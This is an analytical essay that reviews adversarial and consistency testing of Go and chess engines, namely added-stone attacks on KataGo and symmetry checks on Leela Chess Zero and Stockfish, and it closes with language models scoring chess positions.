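A little search made KataGo's moves worse. With 5 simulations, the policy attack needed fewer than a fifth of the queries it needed against the network without search. With so few simulations, search can't correct a bad policy, and the value network's errors can override a good one. When the number of simulations rose from 25 to 50, the success rate of the one-stone policy attack fell from 79 to 21 per cent, and the attack needed seven times as many target queries.

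The two-stone success rates at 50 simulations, 58 and 68 per cent, are 11 and 13 games out of 19. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 36 to 77 per cent and from 46 to 85 per cent. Lan and colleagues defend the choice of 50 simulations by noting that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, was already superhuman with that many. That is still few simulations for KataGo, whose project rates its networks with games at "mid to high hundreds of playouts" per move, roughly ten times as many. Lan and colleagues show one failure at 100 simulations but report no success rate for more than 50 simulations, and the steep fall between 25 and 50 doesn't show where the rate would settle.

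The failures at 50 simulations also took many network calls to find. Running the evaluator on all 89,512 variants by brute force would take 89,512 × 800, or 71.6 million, calls. The filtered search takes (89,512 × 50) + (41,702 × 800), or 37.8 million. For the value attack, filtering reduces the number of calls by a factor of only 1.6.

The target's own simulations account for little of this, since they make up 4.5 million of the 37.8 million calls. The main change is that the filter avoided fewer evaluator queries. On the same games, the search made about 5 evaluator queries per 100 target queries against the bare network, and 47 per 100 against the target with 50 simulations. If the ratio had stayed at 5 per 100, the saving would have been about 9-fold.

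Lan and colleagues don't discuss this change, and its cause isn't clear. Some increase is expected, because as real failures become rarer, more of the variants that look suspicious will be ones where an added stone really did change the position and the target responded correctly. But that increase should be gradual, whereas the ratio jumps from 5 to 40 between one simulation and five, while the attack still succeeds in every game. Perhaps the search wrongly accepted a few stones as worthless, and those stones appear in many pairs that pass the filter and then fail the full check, though the bare network should have the same problem. The experiments with search may also have stored or counted evaluator queries differently. Rerunning the public code and recording why the evaluator rejects each variant could settle this.

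Whatever the cause, the hundredfold speedups apply only to bare networks. An attack on a program that people use needs roughly one evaluator query for every two variants, unless someone finds a better filter.

### What the amateurs could confirm

The evaluator is itself a version of KataGo, so Lan and colleagues had three amateurs check 100 examples drawn at random from all the experiments. The amateurs were ranked 2 kyu, 3 dan and 5 dan, roughly from solid club player to strong amateur.

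The amateurs first saw the original board and the added stones, and judged whether the stones mattered. In 90 per cent of the positions, they confirmed after thinking briefly that the stones were meaningless. They accepted the other 10 per cent after thinking longer and discussing the positions with each other.

Next, the amateurs saw both boards, with the target's original move and its new one, and judged whether the new move was a mistake. They confirmed every error made by a network without search and 70 per cent of those made by a target that searched. Search usually removes plainly bad moves, so the remaining errors are subtler. In one example, KataGo with 100 simulations failed to save a group of white stones, but the amateurs found it hard to work out that the group would die.

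The 30 per cent that they could not confirm may still be real errors, but the only evidence for them is the evaluator's assessment, which might be wrong. If the confirmed share of 70 per cent also held for the 13 games lost to the policy attack at 50 simulations, about 9 of the 19 games would contain a blunder that an amateur could recognise. This estimate is rough because the sample mixed different settings and Lan and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 examples came from targets that searched.

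Two figures in the paper's abstract don't match its results. According to the abstract, the method makes KataGo with 50 simulations play a losing move in 58 per cent of the self-play games. In the results, 58 per cent is the success rate for misjudged positions and the rate for losing moves is 68 per cent, so the abstract understates the finding. The abstract also gives 90 per cent as the share of examples that lead the program to play an obviously inferior move. In the results, 90 per cent is the share of examples whose added stones the amateurs quickly recognised as meaningless, while the share of confirmed bad moves is 100 per cent without search and 70 per cent with it. Pooling those last two shares would give 90 per cent if two thirds of the moves came from networks without search, so the abstract may not be wrong, but the paper never reports a pooled figure. The figures in the results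 are safer to cite.

### The list of recent moves

From the examples, Lan and colleagues concluded that many policy attacks work because the networks rely too much on the last move. In the example described earlier, KataGo missed a large capture at E1, but even the bare network finds it if the input shows White's move at E3 as the latest.

A reply in Hoffmann's 2025 forum thread *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0* quotes David Wu, who wrote KataGo, on why networks receive the recent moves as input. During training, a search much stronger than the network alone chose those moves, so they show which part of the board a strong player thought was important. The network learns to predict the next move as if play so far had been good. This usually helps, but it fails when the last two moves are pointless stones in settled territory, because the network has learned to treat them as moves that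 a strong player had a reason to make.

Lan and colleagues tried a simple repair. They ran the network on each board twice, the second time with the moves reordered so that two earlier moves from the game appeared to be the latest, and averaged the two policies. On the self-play games at τ = 0.5, this cut the success rate of the policy attack on KataGo's network from 84 to 58 per cent with one added stone and from 100 to 89 per cent with two. Both rates are lower than those against KataGo with 25 simulations, although the repair needs only two network calls per position.

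The two-stone attack still worked in 17 of the 19 games, but this is weak evidence that the history is only a small part of the problem, because averaging leaves half the weight on the policy misled by the original history. Suppose the network gives the bad move a probability of 0.9 with the original history and the good move 0.6 with the reordered one. The bad move then averages at least 0.45 and the good move at most 0.35, so the program still blunders even though the network prefers the good move with the reordered history. Using the reordered policy alone, or a network trained without history, would show more clearly how many errors come from the board itself.

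A chess case in which no one was trying to fool the engine suggests how large the effect can be. *How Leela uses history planes* reports that Leela Chess Zero, given only the current position and searching 2,000 nodes, allowed a pin that won its queen. When a different interface also supplied the earlier moves, Leela avoided the mistake. For the same board position after the blunder, the network gave the pinning move a probability of 19.3 per cent with the history and 0.31 per cent without it.

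So the attack found at least two kinds of failure under one name: boards that the network misreads, and ordinary boards that it misreads because the history is misleading. In the published version of their paper, Lan and colleagues distinguish the failures they found from known weaknesses because the known ones occur in normal positions. Ladders, long zigzag chases that Go networks often misjudge, are one such weakness.

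### A second game without human experts

Lan and colleagues also tried the method on NoGo, a variant of Go in which capturing is illegal and a player with no legal move loses. They used a 9 by 9 board and dropped the requirement that the added stones lie in settled territory. The evaluator was an AlphaZero-style program with 800 simulations, and the target was the same program's network without search.

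NoGo has no human experts, so a weaker program took the place of the amateurs. It was a traditional tree search with 1,000 simulations, and it lost all 1,000 of its games against the target network. In 10 of 20 self-play games, the attack found policy failures at τ = 0.5 that this program could verify. An average game had about 10,000 variants, far fewer than in Go.

Using the weaker program makes the check repeatable and removes the doubt about what counts as obvious to a person. But it is less convincing evidence that the mistakes are simple, because a weak player sometimes plays the right move by luck, and a search through thousands of variants has many chances to find a board where that happens. The paper doesn't report how often the weaker program errs where the network is right, which would be a useful comparison.

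The search was 307 times faster than brute force. By the speedup formula, this means about one evaluator query for every 500 target queries.

### Newer KataGo networks

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the attack against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, so the success rates describe a program that is several generations old. The KataGo project switched to a 60-block network for generating training games in January 2022, introduced a new and much stronger series in 2024, and released further networks in March and April 2026. A design based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, followed in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the commercial analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreads in complicated fights with the same number of simulations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how the new design handles pointless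 stones.

Research since 2022 has concentrated on other errors. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer layers into a conventional Go network and raised its accuracy on ladders from 59 to 80 per cent. Co-author Ti-Rong Wu had also worked on the added-stone attack, but their tests covered ladders and circular groups. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu also discusses circular groups as the main known weakness.

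*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) reports the closest recent experiment, which makes trial moves in KataGo positions and measures how much the predicted ownership of the board changes. This measure of tension stayed stable when the number of simulations for the main evaluation varied from 20 to 200. Because it summarises many trial moves, it could stay stable even if one stone in 100,000 made the program blunder. A direct retest would need the old code, a current network and a target with several hundred simulations. If the evaluator ratio were the same as with 50 simulations, the evaluator would again use most of the computing time.

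## Chess positions that an engine scores differently when the board is turned

When the target in the Go experiments was allowed to search, the evaluator used most of the computing time, and its errors could end up in the results. Fluri and colleagues used no evaluator. They had a chess engine, mainly Leela Chess Zero, score pairs of positions whose values must match, and looked for pairs with very different scores.

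### What a violation proves

A consistency check pairs a relation P between positions with a relation Q that their true values must then satisfy. If f(x) is the engine's score for position x, the engine is consistent when its own scores satisfy Q too:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A person must be able to verify both relations without knowing any of the true values. Q can also be an inequality. Outside chess, for example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) later studied checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

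In the chess checks, Q requires the two scores to be equal, or equal with opposite signs where the turn has passed to the other player. Leela scores a position from −1 to +1 for the player to move. Suppose two positions share the true value y, and the engine's scores for them differ by d. Then

d = |f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ |f(x₁) − y| + |f(x₂) − y|

so at least one of the two errors is d/2 or more. If the scores are 0.8 and −0.2, one of them is off by at least 0.5, whatever y is. The filter in the Go study used the same triangle inequality to postpone the evaluator's work, and here it removes the evaluator altogether.

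The size of the difference between the two scores matters more than whether they differ at all. With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a score of 0.3 is strictly speaking always wrong. Most pairs of positions therefore have at least one wrong score, including pairs that pass the check. When a pair fails, the size of the difference gives a lower bound on how wrong at least one of the scores is.

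That bound is weak by the standards of the Go study. Lan and colleagues measured errors on a win-rate scale from 0 to 1, so their lower threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an error of 1 on Leela's scale. The two scores would have to differ by 2 to guarantee an error that large, which means Leela would have to score one board as a certain win and the other as a certain loss.

If an engine scores a position differently when the board is turned, the mismatch doesn't show which score is wrong or whether the engine would play a bad move. Fluri and colleagues considered comparing the chosen moves instead, but decided against it because two very different evaluations can lead to the same move, and a tiny change in score can switch the engine between two equally good moves.

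### The four checks

The forced-move check uses positions with only one legal move, often because the king is in check and has a single square to go to. The player has no choice, so the position must be worth exactly as much after the move as before it.

The board-symmetry check uses positions without pawns or castling rights, because pawns move in only one direction and castling requires the king and rook to be on particular squares. Without them, the rules are the same in every direction, so a position keeps its value when the board is turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflected across either axis or either diagonal. The check applies all seven changes to each position and records the largest difference in the engine's score.

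Colour mirroring, the swap of White's and Black's set-ups, works for any position.

The recommended-move check plays the move Leela considers best and compares the scores before and after. If the move is best, the score should hardly change. Fluri and colleagues allow for a drift of about 1/N, where N is the number of half-moves left in the game, because uncertainty falls as the game goes on. With 20 half-moves left, this drift is 0.05, the smallest difference they count as a failure, so some of the small "failures" near the end of a game may be legitimate changes in score.

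Unlike the other checks, this last one has a P that relies on the engine's own choice of move. If that move is a blunder, the check can fail even though both scores are right. Fluri and colleagues show an example from a master-level game. Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After the move, it gave Black 0 per cent, because White could now force mate.

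For three of the checks, they used 400,000 positions each from a database of master games. Pawnless positions are rare in such games, so for the symmetry check they generated 200,000 at random, each with the same four pieces for both sides. Leela searched 400 nodes per position, with settings that removed nearly all randomness. The table gives the share of positions whose scores differed by more than each threshold.

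| Check | Positions | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetry | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Colour mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

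Large failures are rare, occurring in about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless boards (0.09 per cent) and about 120 of the 400,000 positions from master games (0.03 per cent).

The rows are not directly comparable. A board fails the symmetry check if any of seven comparisons exceeds the threshold, whereas the other checks make one comparison per position. If no board failed more than one comparison, an average failure rate of 2.9 per cent per comparison would produce the 20.2 per cent in the first column. The pawnless boards are also more unusual inputs for the network because they don't come from games. Leela therefore has no earlier moves as input, and the chess example in the previous section showed how much its evaluation can depend on them.

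Colour mirroring finds few failures because Leela's design nearly rules them out. A reply in the forum thread *Input planes for neural network* (2020) explains that Leela's networks always receive the board from White's side, and that the program switches everything round when Black is to move. A position and its colour mirror therefore reach the network in almost the same form. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* says the program also keeps a flag for whether it has flipped the board, which might account for some of the remaining differences. The low failure rate therefore reflects the input format and gives little reason to trust Leela's scores in general.

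The forced-move failures may have a separate cause in how Fluri and colleagues score positions. They give a position the score of its best move, and in this kind of search a move's score is an average over all the simulations that went through it. The score before a forced move therefore averages over every reply the search tried, while the score after it covers only the best reply.

Suppose the search gives 40 per cent of its simulations to a reply worth 0 and 60 per cent to a better reply, found later, worth 0.8. The average is 0.48, so the position before the forced move scores −0.48 and the position after it scores 0.8. The check records a difference of 0.32, although both searches may have covered the same moves and given them the same values. With more nodes, the search would concentrate on the better reply and the gap would shrink. It is unknown how many of the forced-move failures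 arise this way, but not all of them are contradictory judgements.

### Models that misread the board

The checks need only a program's answers, so they also apply to systems that work nothing like Leela. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran several of the checks on six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They gave each model 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated 180 degrees, as text in standard chess notation. They counted a pair as consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

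No model was consistent on more than 10.6 per cent of the pairs, but many of the failures came from misreading the text of the position rather than misjudging the chess. Across the six models, 1,367 rotated positions got no score, and in 1,324 of those answers the model called a legal position illegal or impossible. In 818 of them it said that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour. The same positions before rotation got only 355 such refusals, perhaps because the kings then stood where kings usually stand.

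A consistency check cannot show whether an engine misread a position or misjudged it, since either error makes its two scores disagree. The difference may not matter much to a user, but it matters to someone searching for failures, because a misreading that affects nine pairs in ten can be found without a clever search.

Hu and colleagues also show how a summary can hide failures. Their averages for stability under rotation include only the pairs to which a model gave two ordinary scores. GPT-5.1 did this for 366 of the 500 pairs and DeepSeek's model for only 32. Most of the other models' failures were therefore left out, and GPT-5.1 looked by far the least stable. The share of all pairs that pass is a safer measure.

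They did use an evaluator in one place, because one is needed when P holds only approximately. Nearly half of their original positions still had castling rights, which are lost when the board is rotated, so they used Stockfish to discard pairs that it scored too differently.

### Breeding boards that fail

Random sampling is a slow way to find large failures. Each pawnless board needs eight searches of 400 nodes, and each node takes about one network call, so the 200,000 boards took roughly 640 million calls. These produced 180 failures above 0.5, or one per 3.6 million calls or so. The four checks together took about 1.6 billion calls. All the Leela experiments would have taken 73.5 days on a single graphics processor, but Fluri and colleagues had eight.

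They therefore tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most inconsistent boards, combines and alters them, and repeats. A board's fitness is the difference between Leela's scores for the board and for the same board turned by 180 degrees. This requires no access to the network's internals. A run goes as follows:

1. Generate 1,000 random pawnless boards and compute the fitness of each.
2. Select parents by tournament: draw a random group, apparently 10 per cent of the population, and keep the fittest.
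3. Pair the selected boards at random and cross them by exchanging matching pieces. If both players have a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the two knights can change places with the two bishops.
4. Mutate each board with one randomly chosen rule. The rule may move a piece to a random or adjacent empty square, play a legal move that captures nothing, change the player to move, flip or rotate the board, or replace one type of piece by another for both players.
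5. Repeat for 20 generations, or stop early, and then start again from 1,000 new random boards.

The search ends after 50,000 boards. Crossing and mutation never add a pawn and always leave the two sides with the same pieces, so rotating a descendant board still cannot change its true value. No judge is therefore needed to confirm that P still holds, however much the boards change during the search. The Go search did need a judge, because each added stone might have changed the position's true value.

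Each board needs two searches. At 1,600 nodes per search, the highest search limit in this experiment, this takes 3,200 calls per board and 160 million for all 50,000 boards. The Go search used about as many calls on four games when KataGo ran 50 simulations.

The genetic search found fewer small inconsistencies and more large ones than random sampling of the same number of boards. At 1,600 nodes, it found up to nine times as many failures, and one of its runs found a difference above 1, larger than any in the random sample. Fluri and colleagues ran the algorithm twice and got similar counts, so the advantage is probably not due to luck.

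The factor of nine is uncertain. It comes from the most favourable threshold, and the published rates are so small that rounding matters. In a sample of 50,000, a published rate of 0.01 per cent could mean anywhere from 3 to 7 boards, so a ratio between published rates of 0.09 and 0.01 per cent could be anywhere from 6 to 16. Chance widens the range further, since a method that finds 5 boards on average will usually find between 2 and 9. In their forum post about the study, Fluri and colleagues still give an older figure of 40 times, based on rates of 0.4 and 0.01 per cent. With the same rounding, that ratio could be anywhere from 25 to 75.

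It is also unclear whether the genetic search and random sampling used the same test. The genetic search compares each board with one rotated copy, while the main symmetry check compares it with seven transformed copies and keeps the largest difference. In the study's code, luk-s's *rl-testing-experiments*, the random-sampling script accepts any subset of the symmetries, so the comparison could have used either test. If random sampling used all seven, it had more chances to find a failure on each board, and the comparison understates the genetic search's advantage on large failures. Random sampling would also have run eight engine searches per board instead of two.

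The shortage of small inconsistencies is some evidence that this happened. Boards bred from inconsistent parents should be more inconsistent than random ones at every threshold, unless the random boards were tested more strictly. Alternatively, the search may have settled on sharp positions that Leela usually scores as clear wins on both boards but occasionally gets badly wrong on one, which would produce many tiny differences and a few huge ones.

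A more serious problem is that the failures are related. If a tournament draws 100 boards from 1,000, its winner comes from the fittest 50 more than 99 per cent of the time, so after one generation nearly the whole population descends from those 50. Twenty generations of 1,000 boards use 20,000 of the 50,000-board limit, which allows only two or three full runs, though early stopping would allow more. Within a run, moving an idle rook one square may not change whatever misleads Leela, and the result is a second failure with the same cause. In the extreme case, crossover leaves a board unchanged and mutation rotates it by 180 degrees, which gives the same pair of boards in reverse order.

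Fluri and colleagues describe no step that merges related boards before counting. Random boards are independent, so 5 failures among them are probably 5 different mistakes, but 45 failures from a genetic search might be 45 mistakes or 3. This doesn't matter to someone who wants a single clear example, and the genetic search is the better tool for finding one. Estimating how many distinct weaknesses an engine has requires either grouping related failures before counting them or using a search that keeps an archive of different kinds of failure, as one study of simulated football did.

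### How much search a score needs

In a comment on Fluri and colleagues' forum post, a chess player objected that the study had tested Leela unfairly. The commenter argued that Leela's scores become precise only as it searches more nodes, and that it never closely examines moves it is not going to choose. In one of the published examples, the commenter's own copy of Leela scored the same side as winning on both mirrored boards after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The commenter thought it odd to use days of computing on the whole study but not a few seconds on each position.

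The commenter also doubted that Leela was superhuman at these settings, but withdrew the objection after a private conversation with one of the researchers. In a public reply, that researcher cited a rough estimate that a 2021 version of Leela had a human rating of about 3000 with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. Both are above the rating of any human player.

The main objection holds even without that point. An engine can choose better moves than any person and still give provisional scores, and the averaging in the forced-move check is one way this happens. Whether a provisional score counts as a failure depends on how the engine is used. Someone who reads the evaluation after half a second gets the 400-node score, even if it is wrong, while a tournament opponent faces an engine that has searched far longer.

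The best available answer is in the scaling results. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check, on positions from human games, with different numbers of nodes:

| Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% | 0% |
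| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% | 0% |

When the search grew eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 at the lowest threshold and 6.6 at the 0.25 threshold. The points lie close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each doubling of the search removes a roughly constant share of the remaining failures. If the line continued to the commenter's 12,000 nodes, about 0.009 per cent of positions, or some 36 in 400,000, would still have scores that differ by more than 0.25.

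The objection therefore holds for many of the failures, but probably not for all of them. More search steadily removes inconsistencies, and the largest ones in this check were gone by 1,600 nodes, but the trend shows no point at which they disappear entirely. The extrapolation comes from only one check, on ordinary middlegame positions. The genetic search was still finding failures at 1,600 nodes on pawnless boards, where Leela's policy has had less training and its errors might persist through more search. Errors can survive far more search than that, since Leela still got Plaskett's puzzle wrong after 60 million nodes.

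Failures were also counted separately at each setting, so these rates don't show whether the same positions keep failing. Searching the 180 or so worst pawnless boards again at 12,000 nodes, in all eight orientations, would test this directly. It would take about 17 million calls, less than 3 per cent of the number used to find those boards, and would show which errors persist after a few more seconds of search.

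The commenter's copy of Leela used a different network and found the winning move on one of the published pawnless boards within 125 nodes. The researcher replied that particular pairs don't necessarily carry over between versions, but that early tests suggested similar results overall. The published rates therefore describe one network from 2023 at small search budgets. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* that such checks are not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish, whose inconsistencies shrink sharply with deeper search.

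## Stockfish inconsistencies that disappear with deeper search

*Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2023), by Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues, applied consistency checks to Stockfish 15 and reported many faults. Martin and colleagues ran the same code on the same positions and got nearly the same numbers, but concluded that these revealed no bug. The disagreement is largely about how long Stockfish had to search.

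### What counted as a violation

Méndez and colleagues mostly used relations that resemble the Leela checks. They swapped the colours, reflected the board from left to right or along a diagonal, and compared scores before and after the engine's recommended move. They also used one new relation, which says that replacing a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, should not lower that side's score. There are rare exceptions, since players sometimes promote a pawn to a rook because a queen would cause a draw by stalemate. This relation produced very few violations.

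Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, with 100 to the pawn, and small differences are unavoidable. Méndez and colleagues therefore let a pair of scores x and y pass if it met either of two conditions (after reversing one sign where the colours had changed):

|x − y| / (|x| + |y|) ≤ δ  or  |x − y| ≤ ε

The threshold δ is relative, and ε is absolute, in centipawns. A common middle setting was δ = 0.25 and ε = 25. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 differ by 100 centipawns, but the pair passes because the relative distance is only 0.05. This makes sense, because both scores mean the game is won. Scores of 50 and 150 also differ by 100, but their relative distance is 0.5, so the pair fails. Scores of +5 and −5 have the largest possible relative distance, 1, but pass because they are only 10 centipawns apart.

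### Changing the depth, the positions and the version

With Stockfish 15 at depth 10 and the original positions, Martin and colleagues found that 30.9 per cent of colour-swapped pairs failed at δ = 0.05 and ε = 10, and 10.5 per cent still failed at δ = 0.5 and ε = 100. These figures were close to the published ones, and a second run reproduced them exactly because Stockfish is deterministic on a single processor thread. Results for individual positions matched the original study less closely. In the sixth game of the 2021 world championship match, the original study found four violations at the middle setting and the replication found one, because some scores lay close to the thresholds.

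The violations were therefore reproducible, but the conditions were unusual. A depth-10 search looks only five moves ahead for each side, and the positions included randomly generated boards, endgames and checkmate problems. Only about 600 positions came from real games.

On the original positions, the failure rate for colour swaps rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points at depths 15 and 20, and the rate for recommended moves rose by 5.9, although Martin and colleagues expected deeper search to reduce the violations. The rates for the two reflections fell by less than 2 points. Martin and colleagues don't explain the increase. The checkmate problems may have contributed, because a search to depth 10 often misses the mate on both boards, while a deeper one may find it on one board first and produce an enormous difference.

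Using only the real positions didn't reduce the average failure rate at depth 10 either, but it made the violations smaller. At the loosest thresholds, about 1 per cent of colour-swapped pairs failed, compared with 10 per cent in the full set. Increasing the depth to 20 on these positions lowered the failure rate by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

The larger test used 21,000 Lichess positions, taken from moves 10, 20, 30 and 40 of games between players from amateurs to top grandmasters. At depth 20, left-to-right reflection produced violations in 3.4 per cent of positions, averaged over the thresholds. With an absolute threshold above 30 centipawns, the rate was close to zero, and the other relations gave similar results.

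Switching from Stockfish 15 to 16 made less difference. At depth 10 on the original positions, the failure rate fell by 3.7 points for colour swaps and 0.9 for left-to-right reflection. Part of this drop may come from a change of units. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has scaled its scores so that 1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning, where it used to mean an advantage of about one pawn. A fixed threshold of 25 centipawns therefore represents a different error in each version.

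Martin and colleagues took 200 real positions with more than seven pieces and let Stockfish search for up to 15 minutes without a depth limit. In every case, they found a depth beyond which the violations stopped. This is good evidence that persistent inconsistencies are rare in such positions, although zero cases in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent.

It is also hard to tell whether an inconsistency has disappeared permanently. The replication's main example comes from a game by Magnus Carlsen. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns on the original board and Black ahead by 2.17 on the colour-swapped one. Both scores favour the same player, but they differ by 1.51 pawns, so at least one must be wrong by at least 0.75. At the middle setting, this pair passed at every depth from 12 to 19, failed at 20, 22 and 24, and passed again from 25 to 30.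 Someone who stopped at depth 19, after eight passes in a row, would have concluded that the scores had settled.

### How turning the board changes the score

Engine programmers had known about this behaviour for years. Around the end of 2016, a forum user, tissatussa, in *strange : evaluation differs with colors reversed*, asked why Stockfish scored a position differently after a colour swap. Other users ran Stockfish's evaluation function on the two boards without any search, and the scores matched exactly. The difference therefore had to come from the search. It arises roughly as follows:

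1. Stockfish generates the legal moves by going through the squares in a fixed order. Reflecting the board from left to right turns the move c3–c4 into f3–f4, which may come at a different place in the list.
2. The engine tries to put the most promising moves first. Early in the search it has little information, so moves that look equally good may stay in the order in which it generated them.
3. The first moves it searches set a score that later moves have to beat. A different order therefore leads alpha-beta search to skip different branches.
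4. Stockfish also searches moves to less depth if they come late in the list. A good move may therefore get a deep search on one board and a shallow one on the other.
5. The results guide the next, deeper search. Early differences can spread, but the engine also gains better information for ordering the moves, so the arbitrary starting order usually matters less as the search continues.

The fourth step is essential because plain alpha-beta search returns the same score whatever order it searches the moves in. Suppose a move wins a piece, but the gain appears only after eight half-moves. If the move comes second in the list, Stockfish might search it to depth 9 and see the gain. If it comes twentieth, Stockfish might stop at depth 6 and score the position as roughly equal. Martin and colleagues emphasise pruning and noisy early estimates in their explanation, while one programmer in the forum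 thread pointed to these depth reductions.

To test the explanation, Martin and colleagues changed Stockfish's code so that it considered corresponding moves in the same order on both boards. They counted a difference as explained if the unmodified engine gave the two boards different scores and the modified one gave them exactly the same score. The table shows the results for colour swaps, with differences that appear to be in pawns. The Lichess positions had no castling rights.

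| Positions | Depth | Mean difference | Median difference | Explained by move order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 3.23 | 0.10 | 95.4% |
| Random | 20 | 3.66 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Lichess | 10 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 64.5% |
| Lichess | 20 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Move order clearly accounts for most of the differences at depth 10, but at depth 20 it rarely accounts for the whole difference. Martin and colleagues report that it explains about half the cases at depth 20 if scores within 0.4 pawns of each other count as equal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the median differences were already far below 0.4 pawns before they changed the order, and they don't say how many of these cases started above 0.4 pawns.

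The means are much higher than the medians because of a few enormous differences. In just over 3 per cent of the random positions and 0.4 per cent of the Lichess positions at depth 20, Stockfish found a forced mate on one board and missed it on the other. When Stockfish used the same move order on both boards, the two evaluations came within 0.4 pawns of each other for about 45 per cent of these random pairs and 60 per cent of these Lichess pairs. That leaves large, unexplained differences in about 2 per cent of all random positions and 0.2 per cent of all Lichess positions. Based on a sample, one side seems to be winning easily already in most of these positions, so the missed mate may have little effect on the game.

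Another possible cause is the table where Stockfish stores positions it has already searched. The table has limited space, and a position and its reflection go into different slots, so a long search may overwrite different results on the two boards. This could explain why the explained share falls between depths 10 and 20, but the replication reports no test of it.

### A correct program with an unreliable score

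Martin and colleagues call the behaviour "a feature, not a bug". Making the move order symmetrical would take extra computing time without making Stockfish play better. It also wouldn't make the scores more accurate, because Stockfish could then miss the same winning move on both boards and still pass the consistency check.

The same kind of check can find real bugs when search isn't involved. In the thread started by tissatussa, a programmer of the engine Komodo described flipping the board and comparing the evaluation function's scores directly. This exposed an error with a queen and a rook lined up behind a pawn, where Komodo detected the queen's attack on one board but not on the flipped one. The programmer fixed the error but noted that such fixes rarely make an engine much stronger.

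An illegal move is a fault at any search depth. *Metamorphic Testing of an Artificially Intelligent Chess Game* (Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui, 2020) used relations designed to catch such moves, and tested those relations by planting faults in a program's code. By contrast, a Stockfish score after a short search is only an estimate, which the engine may correct a second later.

Even so, people act on those estimates. Martin and colleagues interviewed four titled players, who all said depth 10 was too shallow to be useful. One said the Chess.com analysis they used ran at depth 18, and another considered depth 30 the minimum for preparing openings. On Lichess, the user DeConscious reported that the analysis restarted at depth 6 after every move and went up to 22 or 23. The Carlsen pair failed at depths 20 and 22, which is within the range that ordinary users see. In the post *Metamorphic Testing,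 Reproducibility, and a Curious Chess Engine Mystery*, Acher (2025), one of the replication's researchers, also singles out this pair but dismisses the discrepancies at low depths as essentially pointless.

How large a difference must be to matter depends on the position. One of the players said 0.3 pawns could be significant in a quiet opening, while 0.4 to 0.5 became critical in the sharper Grünfeld Defence. In chaotic positions, even a loss of 5 pawns could be acceptable if the right moves were hard for a person to find. The replication's cut-off of 0.4 pawns is therefore too generous for some of the uses its interviewees described.

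A user who sees a wrong score at depth 20 gets bad advice, even though the code is working as intended and the Lichess results suggest that large inconsistencies are rare in ordinary positions at that depth. A reported failure therefore has to state the search budget, as in "Stockfish 15 gives these two scores at depth 20 on one thread", so that others can reproduce it. Without the budget, a claim such as "Stockfish misjudges this position" is too vague to check.

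Depth alone is a poor measure of the search budget. Stockfish's *General terms* defines it as a counter for the engine's successive searches, with no simple connection to the depth actually searched. A useful report would also give the Stockfish version, the number of nodes and threads, the memory allotted to stored positions, and scores from several depths. These scores take no extra searching, because Stockfish works up to depth 30 one step at a time and can report a score at each step.

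### The same checks on language models

Acher suggested that these relations might be more useful for weaker players, such as language models that play chess. In a study first released in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, Hu and colleagues had language models evaluate positions. Besides the rotated pawnless boards described in the previous section, they used 500 pairs each for colour swaps, left-to-right reflections and changes of format. In the format pairs, the model received the same position in chess notation and as a description in English. They also included 500 illegal positions, which the models were supposed to reject.

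For each model, the table gives the percentage of all pairs whose two scores were consistent within 300 centipawns and the percentage of illegal positions the model rejected.

| Model | Colour swap | Reflection | Format | Rotation | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.0% | 73.2% | 97.4% | 2.8% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 65.2% | 94.4% | 3.2% | 79.2% |
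| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.2% | 27.2% | 59.8% | 3.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 77.4% | 76.0% | 93.0% | 1.6% | 44.2% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 50.0% | 71.0% | 88.2% | 9.0% | 74.0% |
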